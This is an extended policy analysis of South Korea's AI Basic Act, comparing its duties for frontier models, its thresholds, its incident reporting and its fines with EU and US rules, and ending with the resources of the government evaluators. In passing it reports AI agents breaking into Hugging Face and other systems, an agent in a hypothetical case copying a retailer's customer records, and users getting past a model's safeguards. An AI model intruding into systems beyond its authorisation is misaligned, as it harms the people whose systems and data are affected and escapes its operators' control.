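At the January briefing, the ministry said that almost no model in South Korea or abroad had reached the standard for immediate regulation. That is hard to believe if the standard is judged on compute alone. A cluster of 100,000 leading 2023 chips running at full speed could perform 10^26 operations in less than twelve days, and the largest developers had clusters of that size well before 2026.

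The ministry may have been relying on the other two conditions, a model's design goals and level of risk, which SBS reported it judges along with compute. It may also have lacked the compute totals, since developers rarely publish them. A regulator that waits for companies to identify themselves will not hear from one that has decided it is exempt.

The ministry was describing the market in January, three months before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos. It would be hard to argue that a model with its hacking abilities poses no widespread risk to public safety, so for Mythos and its successors the answer probably depends on the compute total.

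#### Companies that modify someone else's model

The main duties fall on the model's developer, which Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) describes as someone who both develops and provides AI. A company that trains a very large model but never offers it to anyone else is therefore probably outside the Act, and probably outside the EU's AI Act too.

Under the August 2026 draft, a company also takes on the full set of duties if it turns an exempt model into a high-performance one through "substantial modification". Computation for data preparation and fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) counts towards the total, unless it made no substantial contribution to the model's abilities. The draft does not define "substantial" in either place.

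If a developer trains a model with 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the threshold, and a second company fine-tunes it with another 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the total reaches 1.01 × 10^26. The second company did about 6% of the computing but could have to assess risks from all of the model's training, while the original developer would have no obligations to the ministry. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the second company would take over the developer's role only if it added more than 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, a third of the original compute.

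BSA objects that a company in this position cannot see the original training data, test results or known weaknesses, and it is right that such a company would be poorly placed to assess them. It wants the company to be responsible only for the risks that its own changes create. That seems fair, but it would leave nobody in South Korea responsible for risks from the original training.

BSA also points out that the draft does not make clear whether the duties apply to a model or to each system built on it. One language model may be used in hundreds of products, such as translation apps and chatbots. If the duties applied to systems, the same model might need hundreds of overlapping assessments.

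### What the developer must do

A developer of high-performance AI must identify, assess and reduce the model's risks from development through use. It must also set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results of both to the minister.

According to Baker Botts, the ministry's guidelines give methods, examples and forms, and include advice on red-teaming and on monitoring a model in use. Developers can work out training compute by estimating it theoretically, using statistics or adding up hardware logs. These methods might give different results for a company near the threshold.

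Under the September 2025 draft, a developer would submit its first results within three months of confirmation that its system was covered, send an update within a month of a major change or a newly discovered risk, and report every year after that. Millions of people might be using the model by the time the first results were due. A signatory of the EU's Code of Practice must send at least an interim report by the time it releases a model.

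The ministry can check the submission, but the developer chooses the tests and judges the results. Article 32 does not require the developer to wait for a reply before releasing a model, so the public cannot tell from a model's release whether any official has read the assessment.

#### Reporting incidents

The August 2026 draft requires a company to tell MSIT within 24 hours of learning of an incident. Within seven days of that report, the company must describe its initial response, and within 15 days it must explain the cause, the scale of the harm and how it will prevent a repetition. The previous year's draft had allowed seven days, rather than 24 hours, to report a serious incident.

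BSA complains that South Korea's 24-hour deadline is out of step with rules elsewhere, but the European provision it cites, Article 73 of the AI Act, covers high-risk uses such as recruitment tools. The Code of Practice is a closer comparison for frontier models, and it sets a two-day deadline for reporting serious disruption to critical infrastructure. California requires a report within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The Korean deadline is still stricter, mainly because it would apply to every reportable incident.

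The draft's definition of an incident is the more serious problem. It covers "a case in which a risk is actually realized", or in which public safety is seriously harmed, because of a malfunction or a similar cause. Risks include possible infringements of a person's fundamental rights, which BSA notes include privacy, property, equality and freedom of expression under the Korean constitution. A company might arguably have to report a chatbot that wrongly accuses someone of a crime. BSA warns that companies could respond by looking for fewer risks, since risks they never identify are easier to leave out of a report.

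BSA's preferred alternative would limit reports to specified harms such as death, serious injury and major property damage, so it would probably exclude the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The main definitions in California and the EU probably exclude it too. Under the Korean draft, an intrusion into a company's private data could count as an infringement of privacy or property. The ministry could keep this advantage and still reduce the number of trivial reports by listing unauthorised access to other people's computers as a separate type of incident.

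### How MSIT can enforce the Act

The ministry cannot fine a developer just for ignoring Article 32. It has to take several steps first:

1. Under Article 40, MSIT investigates a suspected breach.
2. If it finds one, it can order the company to stop or correct it.
3. If the company disobeys the order, MSIT can fine it up to 30 million won under Article 43.

DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* and Park describe the powers to investigate and give orders. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* lists three breaches subject to fines under Article 43: failing to tell users in advance that a product uses generative or high-impact AI, failing to appoint a local representative, and disobeying an order. IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* also counts three types of violation. Shin & Kim covers the sanctions for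 each duty and lists no direct fine for breaching Article 32.

The law firm Cooley also lists refusing a government inspection as grounds for a fine. If Cooley is right, a company that turns investigators away risks a fine immediately, rather than only after defying an order.

MSIT can fine a company directly for failing to say that its customer-service chatbot runs on AI. But if the company never assesses whether its most powerful model could help someone build a weapon, the ministry must first investigate and issue an order, and can fine the company only if it disobeys.

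The fine alone will not deter a frontier developer. California can seek up to $1 million for a violation, almost 50 times the Korean fine, and the EU could fine a company with €20 billion in turnover up to €600 million, roughly 30,000 times the Korean fine. A suspension order is the more serious threat. Cooley notes that MSIT can order a company to suspend a service that endangers safety. A large company with Korean customers would very likely obey because openly defying a government is bad for business, even though the fine for disobeying would be about the same as for failing to appoint a representative.

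#### The grace period

MSIT announced a grace period of at least one year, so it cannot end before 22 January 2027. The ministry has set no end date. The duties have applied throughout the grace period.

During this period the ministry generally defers investigations and fines, according to the International Trade Administration, part of the U.S. Commerce Department. It makes exceptions for serious social harm, such as loss of life or human-rights violations. The law firm Shin & Kim says the deferral also covers corrective orders. A fine for breaching Article 32 requires a prior investigation and order, so a developer that submitted nothing in 2026 faced little risk of a fine unless its model had caused serious social harm.

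That seems backwards for this kind of risk. A grace period makes sense for a small company learning to label its images, because a few months of mistakes would do limited harm. But the point of assessing a frontier model is to find the danger before it hurts anyone, and by the time an exception applies, the assessment is too late. The companies that could afford 10^26 FLOP also need extra time less than a start-up does, since most already publish safety frameworks and have specialist staff.

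#### Foreign companies

The Act applies to conduct abroad that affects Korean users or the Korean market. Because an inspector from Seoul can't easily visit an office in San Francisco, Article 36 requires some foreign companies with no address or place of business in South Korea to appoint a local representative. A company needs one if any of these conditions holds:

- its total revenue in the previous year reached 1 trillion won, or about $680 million;
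- its revenue from AI services reached 10 billion won, or about $7 million;
- it had more than a million Korean users a day, on average, in the last three months of the previous year;
- MSIT has fined it for disobeying an order.

The representative submits the company's safety results under Article 32 and deals with the ministry on high-impact systems. The last condition requires even a small foreign developer to appoint a representative if it has ignored the ministry once, so that officials have a contact in future.

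Failing to appoint a representative can bring a fine of up to 30 million won without an earlier order, so it is easier to punish than failing to assess the model. Requiring a representative makes communication more reliable, but it doesn't give the ministry access to the model, and the weights and the people who trained them may all stay abroad.

### High-impact uses

The Act's rules on sensitive uses of AI are separate from those on powerful models. Eichen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes three tracks: transparency for generative and high-impact AI, safety for frontier models, and broader duties for high-impact AI. A simple program that scores loan applications can be high-impact even if training it took little computing power.

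*Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, lists the areas: energy, drinking water, health care, medical devices, nuclear safety, biometric identification in criminal investigations, decisions such as hiring and lending, transport, public services, and the assessment of schoolchildren. The government can add others by decree. A system in one of these areas counts only if it may significantly affect people's lives, safety or fundamental rights.

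Before offering a system, a company must decide for itself whether it is high-impact. If it is, the company must plan how it will manage risks, explain the system's results, protect users and keep a human in charge. It must publish the main points and keep its records for five years. Under the Act, the company should also try to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights, and government buyers must give priority to products that have had such an assessment. Breaking these rules can lead to a corrective order.

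The ministry has interpreted the category narrowly. At its January briefing, it said that a system counts only if it works without human intervention, and that so far only vehicles at Level 4 or above, which drive themselves without needing a human to take over, met the test. On this reading, a tool that ranks job applicants would fall outside the rules as long as a manager made the final choice, even if the manager nearly always picked the top-ranked applicant.

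A company that is unsure of a system's status can ask MSIT to confirm it. By mid-September 2026 the ministry had received little more than ten such requests, according to 이 (2026), in *[단독] 생명·안전 침해 땐 'AI 책임' 부과… "한국, 속도 늦출 여유 없다"*. MSIT estimates that the Act applies to about 1,800 of the country's 2,500 AI companies, so fewer than 1% of the companies covered had asked.

The number may be low for reasons other than companies ignoring the law. Many of the 1,800 only have to label generated content, and the ministry had already told nearly everyone else that their systems didn't count. ZDNet Korea's *정부, AI기본법 시행 임박…"AI 산업 진흥·신뢰 우선"* (2026) reports that companies can also get confidential and even anonymous advice from a help desk, which a cautious lawyer would probably try before describing the product to the ministry. Still, with so few cases, the ministry has had little chance to find out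 where its definition goes wrong.

MSIT is collecting examples of harm and revising its guidelines on high-impact AI. It hopes to finish in January 2027 and promises to publish the new guidelines by mid-2027 at the latest, so the grace period could end before companies have them.

### The Korean AI Safety Institute

South Korea's AI Safety Institute (the Korean AISI) opened in November 2024, a month before the Assembly passed the Act. Article 12 now gives the institute a basis in statute, which CAISI lacks. Article 12 is in the chapter on national AI bodies, next to the presidential council on AI strategy, according to the official English headings from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (KLRI, 2026). Article 40 gives the power to investigate companies to the minister.

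The institute is therefore more like a laboratory than a regulator. Cooley says its job is to evaluate AI risks and develop standards. In October 2026 it was still building a national safety evaluation system, according to 정 (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ③ AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니*, a newspaper report on a visit there.

Under Article 32, the ministry receives a developer's account of its model, but the developer does not have to hand over the model itself. To test a foreign frontier model before release, the institute needs the developer's cooperation, much as CAISI does. The institute signed agreements with OpenAI in June 2026 and with Kakao, which runs South Korea's dominant messaging app, in September.

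The two companies are useful to it in different ways, and work with one doesn't replace work with the other. OpenAI trains some of the models most likely to meet the conditions in Article 32, but it trains them abroad and may care far more about a model's American release date than about a Korean tester's schedule. Kakao is close by and almost everybody in the country uses its products, so testing them could reveal Korean-language problems that an American evaluator would miss.

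The institute also helps Korean companies with foreign rules. In July 2026 it published a Korean-language guide to the EU's Code of Practice (인공지능안전연구소, *EU 인공지능법 범용인공지능(GPAI) 실천강령(CoP) 한글 안내서 발간*, 2026).

### Whether South Korea was first

When the Act took effect, Korean officials called its safety duties for frontier AI a world first. Jie (2026) reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that South Korea was the first country to formally establish such requirements.

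The EU's duties for frontier models began on 2 August 2025, according to the Korean AISI's announcement of its guide to the Code. That was nearly six months before the Korean Act took effect. California's law took effect three weeks before the Korean Act. The claim that South Korea was the first country to impose such duties holds if "first country" is read very literally, since the EU is not a country and California is only a state, but the same kind of duty already applied in the EU's 27 countries.

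The European Commission had no power to enforce its rules until August 2026, but officials cannot defend the claim on that basis. MSIT had deferred its own enforcement until 2027 at the earliest, and the Commission was already sending out requests for information by then.

Park claims more narrowly that South Korea was the first to fully implement a "horizontal" AI law, meaning a single set of rules across all sectors. This is easier to defend, because all of the Korean duties began on the same day, while the EU is introducing its Act in stages and has postponed its rules on high-risk uses until December 2027 and later. But "fully" is generous, because the Korean law's notice on frontier safety was still a draft seven months later.

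### Too weak or too broad?

Civic groups say that the Act regulates almost nothing. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* reports criticism that the government's decree added no sectors to the high-impact list, leaving surveillance AI off it. Groups including the lawyers' association Minbyun had wanted bans on certain uses of AI, as in the EU. The National Human Rights Commission, a state body, objected in 2025 to proposals to postpone enforcement.

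Park identifies a flaw that covering more sectors would not fix. The Act mostly protects "users", the people or companies that receive an AI product, rather than the people the product affects. When a company buys software to screen job applicants, the company is the user. The seller has to tell it that the product relies on high-impact AI, but a rejected applicant may never hear about it. Only the assessment of effects on fundamental rights is meant for people like the applicant, and the Act merely asks companies to make an effort to carry one out. Park thinks this confusion of users with affected people may partly reflect MSIT's long experience as a telecoms regulator, where the job is to protect customers.

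Industry has the opposite complaint. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from a Washington think tank that generally favours light regulation, argued that the Act's broad definitions and blunt triggers could direct oversight at the wrong targets, and called on the Assembly to narrow the definition of "AI system". Korean start-ups have complained that the Act is a burden they were not ready for. The Act's text also does not distinguish between companies that train a model and those that only use it in a product, so the ministry has to decide which obligations apply to each.

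Both sides can be right, because the Act's wording is broad and the ministry interprets it narrowly. Today a hospital can use AI to help diagnose patients without any of the high-impact duties if a doctor is involved. A later minister could interpret the Act differently without asking the Assembly to amend it. Meanwhile, patients have little protection, and the company selling the software cannot be sure how long its exemption will last.

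For frontier models, the criticism that the law is too weak is much stronger than the criticism that it is too burdensome. The duties apply to very few companies, all of them rich. BSA's objections to the draft notice are mostly requests for clearer wording, which the ministry could grant without weakening the requirements.

#### Plans to amend it

The Assembly amended the Act twice before it took effect, by laws dated 1 October 2025 and 20 January 2026, according to KLRI. The amended text has new articles on research institutes and on help with the cost of using AI products. The safety and transparency duties remain in Articles 31 to 36.

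Larger changes are under discussion. In March 2026 MSIT set up a working group of academics, companies and civil society to find faults in the law. BSA, which takes part, expects the group to consider whether training compute is still a suitable threshold, whether the safety duties should apply to models or systems, and who should bear them. The presidential council on AI strategy has separately called for amendments to the law in its national action plan. Park supports them, but he is not neutral, because he chaired the group whose draft was a prototype for that part of the plan.

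The government is unlikely to use the review to slow developers down. Bae Kyung-hoon, the deputy prime minister who runs MSIT, said in September that South Korea was in no position to slow AI development, and talked about taking responsibility for its speed. His ministry can change the compute threshold through the decree and tighten the reporting deadlines by notice. The Assembly would have to amend the Act to make a breach of Article 32 finable in itself or to raise the 30 million won limit on fines.

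## One model under all three systems

An American company with $20 billion in yearly turnover decides to build a general-purpose model and sell it in the United States, the European Union and South Korea. It will train the model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and the model will turn out to be very good at breaking into computer systems. The company is fictional, but the rules are those in force, or already due to take effect, in early December 2026. Assume that it has signed the EU's Code of Practice, the White House Accord and an agreement with CAISI, and that it keeps to this schedule:

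- 1 February 2027: the company commits the computing power for training.
- 31 May: training ends.
- 2 August: a group of security companies gets the model.
- 1 September: the public gets it.

### Before release

The EU deadline comes first. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should estimate their compute before the main training run starts. The company knows on 1 February that it will pass 10^25 FLOP, so it must notify the Commission by 15 February. In the notification, the company gives its estimate to two significant figures and explains its method.

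The company could add an argument that its model poses no systemic risk, but this would almost certainly fail. The Commission takes into account how far a model exceeds the threshold, in this case twentyfold, and doesn't accept planned safeguards as a reason for an exemption. The company would also have to carry out its duties while the Commission considered the argument.

California's SB 53 applies once a developer begins a training run above 10^26 FLOP, so the company needs a published safety framework by then. New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027, requires one too. South Korea probably requires nothing yet, because its AI Basic Act applies to companies that both develop and provide AI, and nobody outside the company has the model.

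The federal government can ask the company to submit its model for testing but cannot require it. The company can ask officials whether its unfinished model counts as a covered frontier model, which is likely given the model's hacking ability. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before the security companies get the model, starting no earlier than 3 July. CAISI may want to test a version without safeguards. Under the Accord, the company has also promised to have an outside auditor and to run controls during training. It could withdraw from all of these arrangements without breaking any federal testing law.

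The August release to security companies may bring forward the developer's reporting deadline in the EU. Under the AI Act, a developer places a model on the EU market when it first supplies it there in the course of business, even free of charge. If one of the security companies is in Munich, the model reaches the EU market on 2 August, and the AI Office should have the developer's report on the model's risks by that day. An interim report would give the developer until 23 August to finish the full one. If all the security companies are outside the EU, the report can wait until 1 September.

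When the company releases the model to the public, California requires it to publish a summary of its risk assessments. South Korea requires it to tell users that the product relies on generative AI. If the company has no Korean office, it also needs a local representative there, because its turnover is about 30 times the legal threshold.

### After release

The Korean ministry, MSIT, receives its first account of the model's risks long after the model's public release. The company has three months to submit its results once it determines that the model meets all three conditions of Article 32, so if it decides this on release day, the results are due on 1 December. According to Eichen, the ministry's guidance calls for quarterly updates and for assessments by a group independent of the development, business and marketing teams. The EU's Code requires a new report on the company's most capable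 models at least every six months, so the AI Office should have one by 1 March 2028.

Suppose that on 10 October an AI agent running on the model breaks into an online retailer with customers in Seoul and Paris and copies their records. MSIT's draft notice gives the model's developer 24 hours to report this, while the Code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Californian officials would probably not hear of it, because nobody has died or been injured. No federal testing rule requires a report.

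BSA (2026), the software trade association, points out that the Korean draft doesn't specify whether the 24-hour deadline runs from when a company first suspects an incident, reasonably believes one has happened, or confirms it. A company that takes a week to confirm an incident could be six days late or on time, depending on which of these applies.

### Who can stop it

None of the three governments can block the release just by withholding permission, but each can intervene.

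The U.S. Commerce Department could send an export-control letter like the one Anthropic received in June 2026. It could do so before release, since that letter covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. A developer with many foreign engineers might struggle to finish its model under such a letter. The Commission could order the company to restrict or withdraw the model after an evaluation raised serious concern. In an urgent case, it could keep the model off the market based on a preliminary finding that the company had breached the Act. MSIT could investigate and then order the company to suspend the service.

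Lawyers disagree about how much of its power South Korea's MSIT could use in the Act's first year. Eichen writes that MSIT kept its authority to issue corrective orders during the grace period, while Shin & Kim understood those orders to be deferred. The grace period may have ended by the September release.

These orders would also differ in reach. A Korean order would close the market in one country, and a European order would close it in 27. An American letter would restrict only foreign persons, but the June letter took Anthropic's models offline worldwide.

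### What the fines leave out

The Commission could fine this company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or $600 million, which the company earns in 11 days. South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, which the company earns in about half a minute. That is just under $20,000 at the exchange rate in the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*.

The ratio of the EU's maximum fine to South Korea's would be smaller for a smaller company, because only the EU's limit rises with turnover. Semafor's *South Korea poised to trump EU in AI safety laws* (2026) compares the Korean fine with the EU's alternative maximum of €15 million ($17.6 million). For a developer small enough to face that limit, the ratio is about 880 to 1.

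California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation falls between the South Korean and European fines and is one six-hundredth of the European fine. There is no federal fine for refusing a safety test.

By this measure the EU is very strict, South Korea hardly regulates at all and Washington doesn't regulate. But a company also loses money when it can't sell its product. Suppose that half of the company's sales everywhere depend on the new model, and that it makes 20% of its sales in the EU and 2% in South Korea:

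- An American letter that kept the model offline worldwide for 18 days, as long as the June controls on Anthropic lasted, would cost about $490 million in sales.
- A European order that kept it off the market for six months would cost $1 billion.
- A Korean suspension of one month would cost about $17 million, more than 800 times the maximum fine.

The percentages are invented, and the calculations leave out customers who switch to a rival and never return. Even so, a US measure that carries no fine could cost the company nearly as much as the largest fine the EU could impose.

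The European Commission can impose a fine only after a formal procedure, and by early December 2026 it had imposed none under these rules. Lutnick's letter took effect the day it arrived. The letter is probably the greater worry for the company, although the company can do more to avoid a fine because it knows which duties it has to meet.

### Changing the case

#### A model of 3 × 10^25 FLOP

If the company uses 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the EU's presumption still applies, but the company now has a chance of rebutting it, because the European Commission treats "high-impact capabilities" as a level that rises over time. If rivals are training with 30 times as much compute, the company could submit forecasts showing that its model will lag behind. The model's hacking skills would weaken that case. If the Commission accepts the forecasts and the finished model is much better than predicted, the company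 has to notify the Commission again, which can reverse its decision.

South Korea's Article 32 does not apply, regardless of the model's capabilities, because the model was trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. The model is also too small to be a frontier model under the laws in California and New York. Executive Order 14409 still applies, because the NSA's threshold is based on hacking ability and the order, as printed in the Federal Register, contains no compute figure.

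#### A small specialised hacking model

The AI Act's rules for models would almost certainly not cover a model trained with only 5 × 10^22 FLOP that finds flaws in software, writes code to exploit them and does little else. The Commission's guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Computer code counts as language, but this model's training used too little compute. Even above the threshold, a model that can do only a narrow set of tasks is outside the rules, and the guidelines give chess programs and weather models as examples. The Commission can designate models below 10^25 FLOP, but only if they are general-purpose.

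Article 32 doesn't cover the model either. The Korean rules on high-impact AI could apply if someone used it in a listed area, such as energy supply. But according to Eichen, the ministry's guidelines generally exempt a system if a person with proper authority substantively reviews its output and makes the final decision, though in some sectors human oversight isn't considered. An August 2026 bill would help fill this gap. According to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026), Kim Sung-won and other members of the National Assembly want the state to be able to designate and manage models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety.

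The government may prefer to act partly through a different law. The AI Basic Act excludes defence and national security, and 세계일보's *정부, AI 입법 기준 통일…초지능·사이버보안 등 7개 TF 가동* reports that the presidential AI council decided in November to pursue separate legislation for them. For other subjects, ministries are to consider amending the Basic Act or another existing law before writing a new one. A hacking model could plausibly be treated as a national security matter or as one of these other subjects.

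Only the American order clearly covers this model, because the order's coverage depends on what a model can do in cyber operations. The company can decline to take part in the review, but the Commerce Department could still restrict foreign access to the model by letter.

#### Open weights from a Chinese firm

If a Chinese firm trained the model instead and posted its weights for anyone to download, it would have the same duties under EU law as the American company, including appointing a representative in the EU. Under the Commission's guidelines, uploading a model to a public repository that people in the EU can use places it on the market, wherever the firm is based. The exemptions for open-source developers don't cover models with systemic risk.

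The developer could avoid its EU obligations by clearly forbidding use of the model in the EU. If a European company built the model into a product anyway, the Commission would treat that company as the model's provider, and the company would have to assess a model whose training it never saw. The Commission could order either firm to withdraw the model, but could not make users delete their copies. It would also struggle to collect a fine from a firm with no assets in Europe.

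The Korean Act covers foreign companies whose AI affects Korean users, and this model passes the compute threshold. The firm must appoint a local representative if its total revenue is above 1 trillion won, so a Chinese technology giant would need one. A start-up that gives its model away might not need one, because it would have no revenue from AI services and its count of daily users would probably not include people who ran the model on their own computers.

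The United States has the least power over this firm. The executive order works only if developers volunteer, and export controls are meant to keep technology from leaving the country. CAISI can download the model and test what it can do without anyone's permission. The Commerce Department has a separate power to restrict foreign technology that threatens national security, which it used in 2024 to bar the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software to Americans. Similar action could stop American companies from offering the Chinese model as a service, but it would do little about copies already on private computers.

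#### A model used only inside the company

Instead of selling the model, the company might use it only to write its own software and help train its successors. California's SB 53 covers this, since it requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their frontier models (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*). The federal order lets developers submit models still in development, but its 30 days count back from a release to partners, which would never happen in this case. An export-control letter could keep the company's foreign employees from using the model.

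Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, considers it an open question whether the EU's AI Act applies. The main obstacle is that the duties fall on developers that place a model on the market. He sets out an argument that gets round it:

1. The Act covers anyone who puts an AI system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union".
2. To do much useful work, a model needs tools, permissions and access to files. Once the company adds these, it has built a system.
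3. According to the Act's preamble, a developer that builds its own model into its own system, and puts that system into service, has placed the model on the market.
4. So the duties for models apply.

The phrase "in the Union" is a problem if only staff in California use the system, although Pistillo also relies on a clause about systems whose output people use in the EU. The third step depends on *Recital 97* in the EU AI Act's preamble. The recital states that models with systemic risk should always meet the relevant duties, but it also contains an exemption for models used for "purely internal processes" that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.

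The Commission's guidelines offer a firmer basis. They treat a company's internal use of a model as placing it on the market if the process it is used for is essential for providing a product or service to others. A model that writes most of the code for the company's chatbot would probably qualify. It is less clear whether a model that only runs experiments for a future model would.

The company could also claim the exemption for models built and used solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo reads this exemption narrowly, comparing it with the EU's chemicals law, which distinguishes small-scale scientific work under controlled conditions from research aimed at making a product. A company that uses its model to build its next commercial model is developing a product. This reading is convincing, because otherwise an AI developer could describe most of its work as science.

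South Korea's position is no clearer. Eichen reports that the ministry's guidance excludes internal use for experiments, testing or reference, but a model that does much of a company's daily work doesn't clearly fall under that exclusion. 조 reports in *한경협 "사내 업무용 AI 규제 명확히 해야"…19개 개선 건의* that in October 2026 a large business federation told MSIT that companies could not tell whether the Act applied to AI they had developed and used only themselves or shared with affiliates. The federation wants ordinary internal tools exempted, so it has reason to stress the confusion, but the Act's definition of a developer does leave the question open for AI shared with affiliates.

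#### A danger found after release

In the last variant, the company releases the model as planned. In November a researcher shows that the model, with a new kind of software tool, can shut down a factory's control systems, though nobody has used it to do so.

Since no harm has occurred, the company probably has no incident to report in any of the three places. South Korea has the most specific rule for this situation. The company must send MSIT an update within a month of finding a new risk. In the EU, the company must assess risks throughout the model's life, and the Code requires a new report when something undermines the old one. The Commission could also evaluate the model and require restrictions.

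The federal government's 30 days of early access ended before the release, and the company has no obligation to tell officials about the discovery. CAISI's agreement lets it test the model again. The Commerce Department could also step in quickly, as it did when it learned that users could bypass the safeguards on Claude Fable 5.

All of these rules work only if the company hears about the danger. BSA says a developer may not know about incidents that occur when other businesses use its model unless those businesses tell it.

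### Which system is strictest

None of the three systems is the strictest on every measure. The EU has the largest fines, the lowest compute threshold and the widest powers to examine a model. South Korea has the shortest deadline for reporting incidents and the smallest fine. The American federal review is the easiest to refuse, yet by early December 2026 the United States was the only one of the three known to have forced a frontier model offline. The American order is also the only scheme that clearly covers a small hacking model.

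A company that wants to avoid paperwork would find the United States the most lenient and the European Union the strictest, but one that fears suddenly losing its customers might reverse that order. South Korea looks lenient by either measure for now, but would look stricter if MSIT started issuing suspension orders.

| Question | United States | European Union | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| What law does the review rest on? | Voluntary agreements and an executive order, with export-control law in the background; binding state laws | The AI Act, a binding regulation | The AI Basic Act and its decree, both binding |
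| What triggers it? | A developer's consent, plus hacking ability above a classified threshold under the order; 10^26 FLOP and revenue above $500 million for the main state duties | More than 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | At least 10^26 FLOP, advanced technology and a risk of widespread harm, all together |
| What may the reviewer demand? | Nothing by law in federal testing; published frameworks and incident reports under state law | Documents, access to the model and its weights, and changes to reduce risk | The developer's own assessment, incident reports and answers in an investigation |
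| What follows a bad result or a refusal? | No federal fine for refusing a test; possible loss of foreign access; state penalties of up to $1 million in California and $3 million in New York | A fine of up to $600 million for this company; restriction, withdrawal or recall | An order to correct or suspend; a fine of about $20,000 for defying it |

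## Do the reviewers have the access, staff and tests they need?

The European Commission can fine a developer hundreds of millions of dollars, but it first has to find something wrong. Finding problems requires people who know how to test a model, enough access and computing power to test it properly, and tests hard enough that some of the newest models fail. In late 2026 none of the three governments had all of these. CAISI had skilled testers but very little money. The AI Office had strong rights of access but had not announced any tests of a model. The Korean AISI depended on developers agreeing to give it access.

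### Money and staff

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A company with $20 billion in yearly turnover takes in that much in less than four and a half hours. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July, puts the total at about $15 million by including half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund.

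The UK AI Security Institute does similar work with almost six times the US center's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, gives a funding ratio of eight to one, apparently without counting the loan. Both ratios imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

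Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told a House hearing in July that CAISI would benefit from more money. The people it needs could easily earn more in the private sector, so he wants to attract them for limited "tours of duty". A House bill, H.R. 9363, would establish the centre in law and give it $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the work will eventually need about $100 million.

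CAISI has a small budget, but Transformer reports that many people consider its staff some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI. The centre's leadership has been unstable. In April the White House removed its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His successor resigned within months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

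Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials will soften findings that the industry dislikes. Others hope that being closer to the president will bring the centre more money and attention. Both could happen, but the next director has a strong reason not to displease the White House, which can remove a director in less than a week.

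The AI Office's 40 safety staff have to prepare tests, read developers' risk reports and follow up on incidents. The Commission's scientific panel of 60 experts can alert the office, but the office still has to carry out the evaluation itself or hire someone who can.

The Commission may find hiring difficult, because it checks candidates for recent contracts with developers, and the most experienced evaluators often have them. One example is METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do on their own. Its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September as partnerships. If those partnerships count as contracts, the Commission might have to pass over one of the best candidates. The rule is still sensible, because a tester that hopes for more work from OpenAI has a reason to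 be lenient.

The Korean AISI also expects to rely on outside testers. Its director, Kim Myung-joo, told ZDNet Korea in November that the institute cannot do every evaluation itself, because judging whether a model helps someone make dangerous chemicals takes different expertise from judging whether it is addictive for teenagers. He wants specialist companies to do much of the testing and the institute to help them reach an international standard.

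### Access, clearances and computing power

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that outside evaluators often get limited model access, information and time, which makes their results less reliable. The EU's Code of Practice asks developers to give the evaluators they bring in "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means, so a developer could argue that ordinary use of the finished model is enough.

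The Commission's own evaluators can demand much more, while CAISI gets only what developers agree to supply. The Korean AISI has the weakest position of the three. Kim said companies do not invite the institute in just because it wants to test something, and he wants diplomacy and new rules to secure access before release. He added that the institute cannot approve or stop a release. It gives evidence to companies and the government, which make the decision.

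CAISI has the easiest access to people with security clearances. News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* (May 2026) describes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from across the government that CAISI brings together and that can join its tests. The AI Office has no comparable group of its own. The EU's treaties leave national security to each member state, so the office has to ask national agencies for secret information about, say, a foreign hacking group, and they can refuse.

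But CAISI's advantage may be shrinking. A presidential memorandum in June discussed threats from AI and mentioned security officials but not CAISI, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

Computing power matters more than it did when reviewers mostly tested chatbots. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), many early evaluations simply prompted the model as a user would. To test an AI agent, reviewers have to give it tools and a simulated environment, then watch it work through a long task, usually many times. In one test that CAISI used in July, each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that models process.

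Kim has asked the South Korean government for a test site that Korean companies could share, with the hardware and tools to run AI models and no connection to outside networks. The isolation would help to prevent accidents like the break-ins by Anthropic's models.

### What the reviewers have produced

CAISI said in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Very few of these evaluations are public, and the best-known recent ones are about Chinese models that anyone can download.

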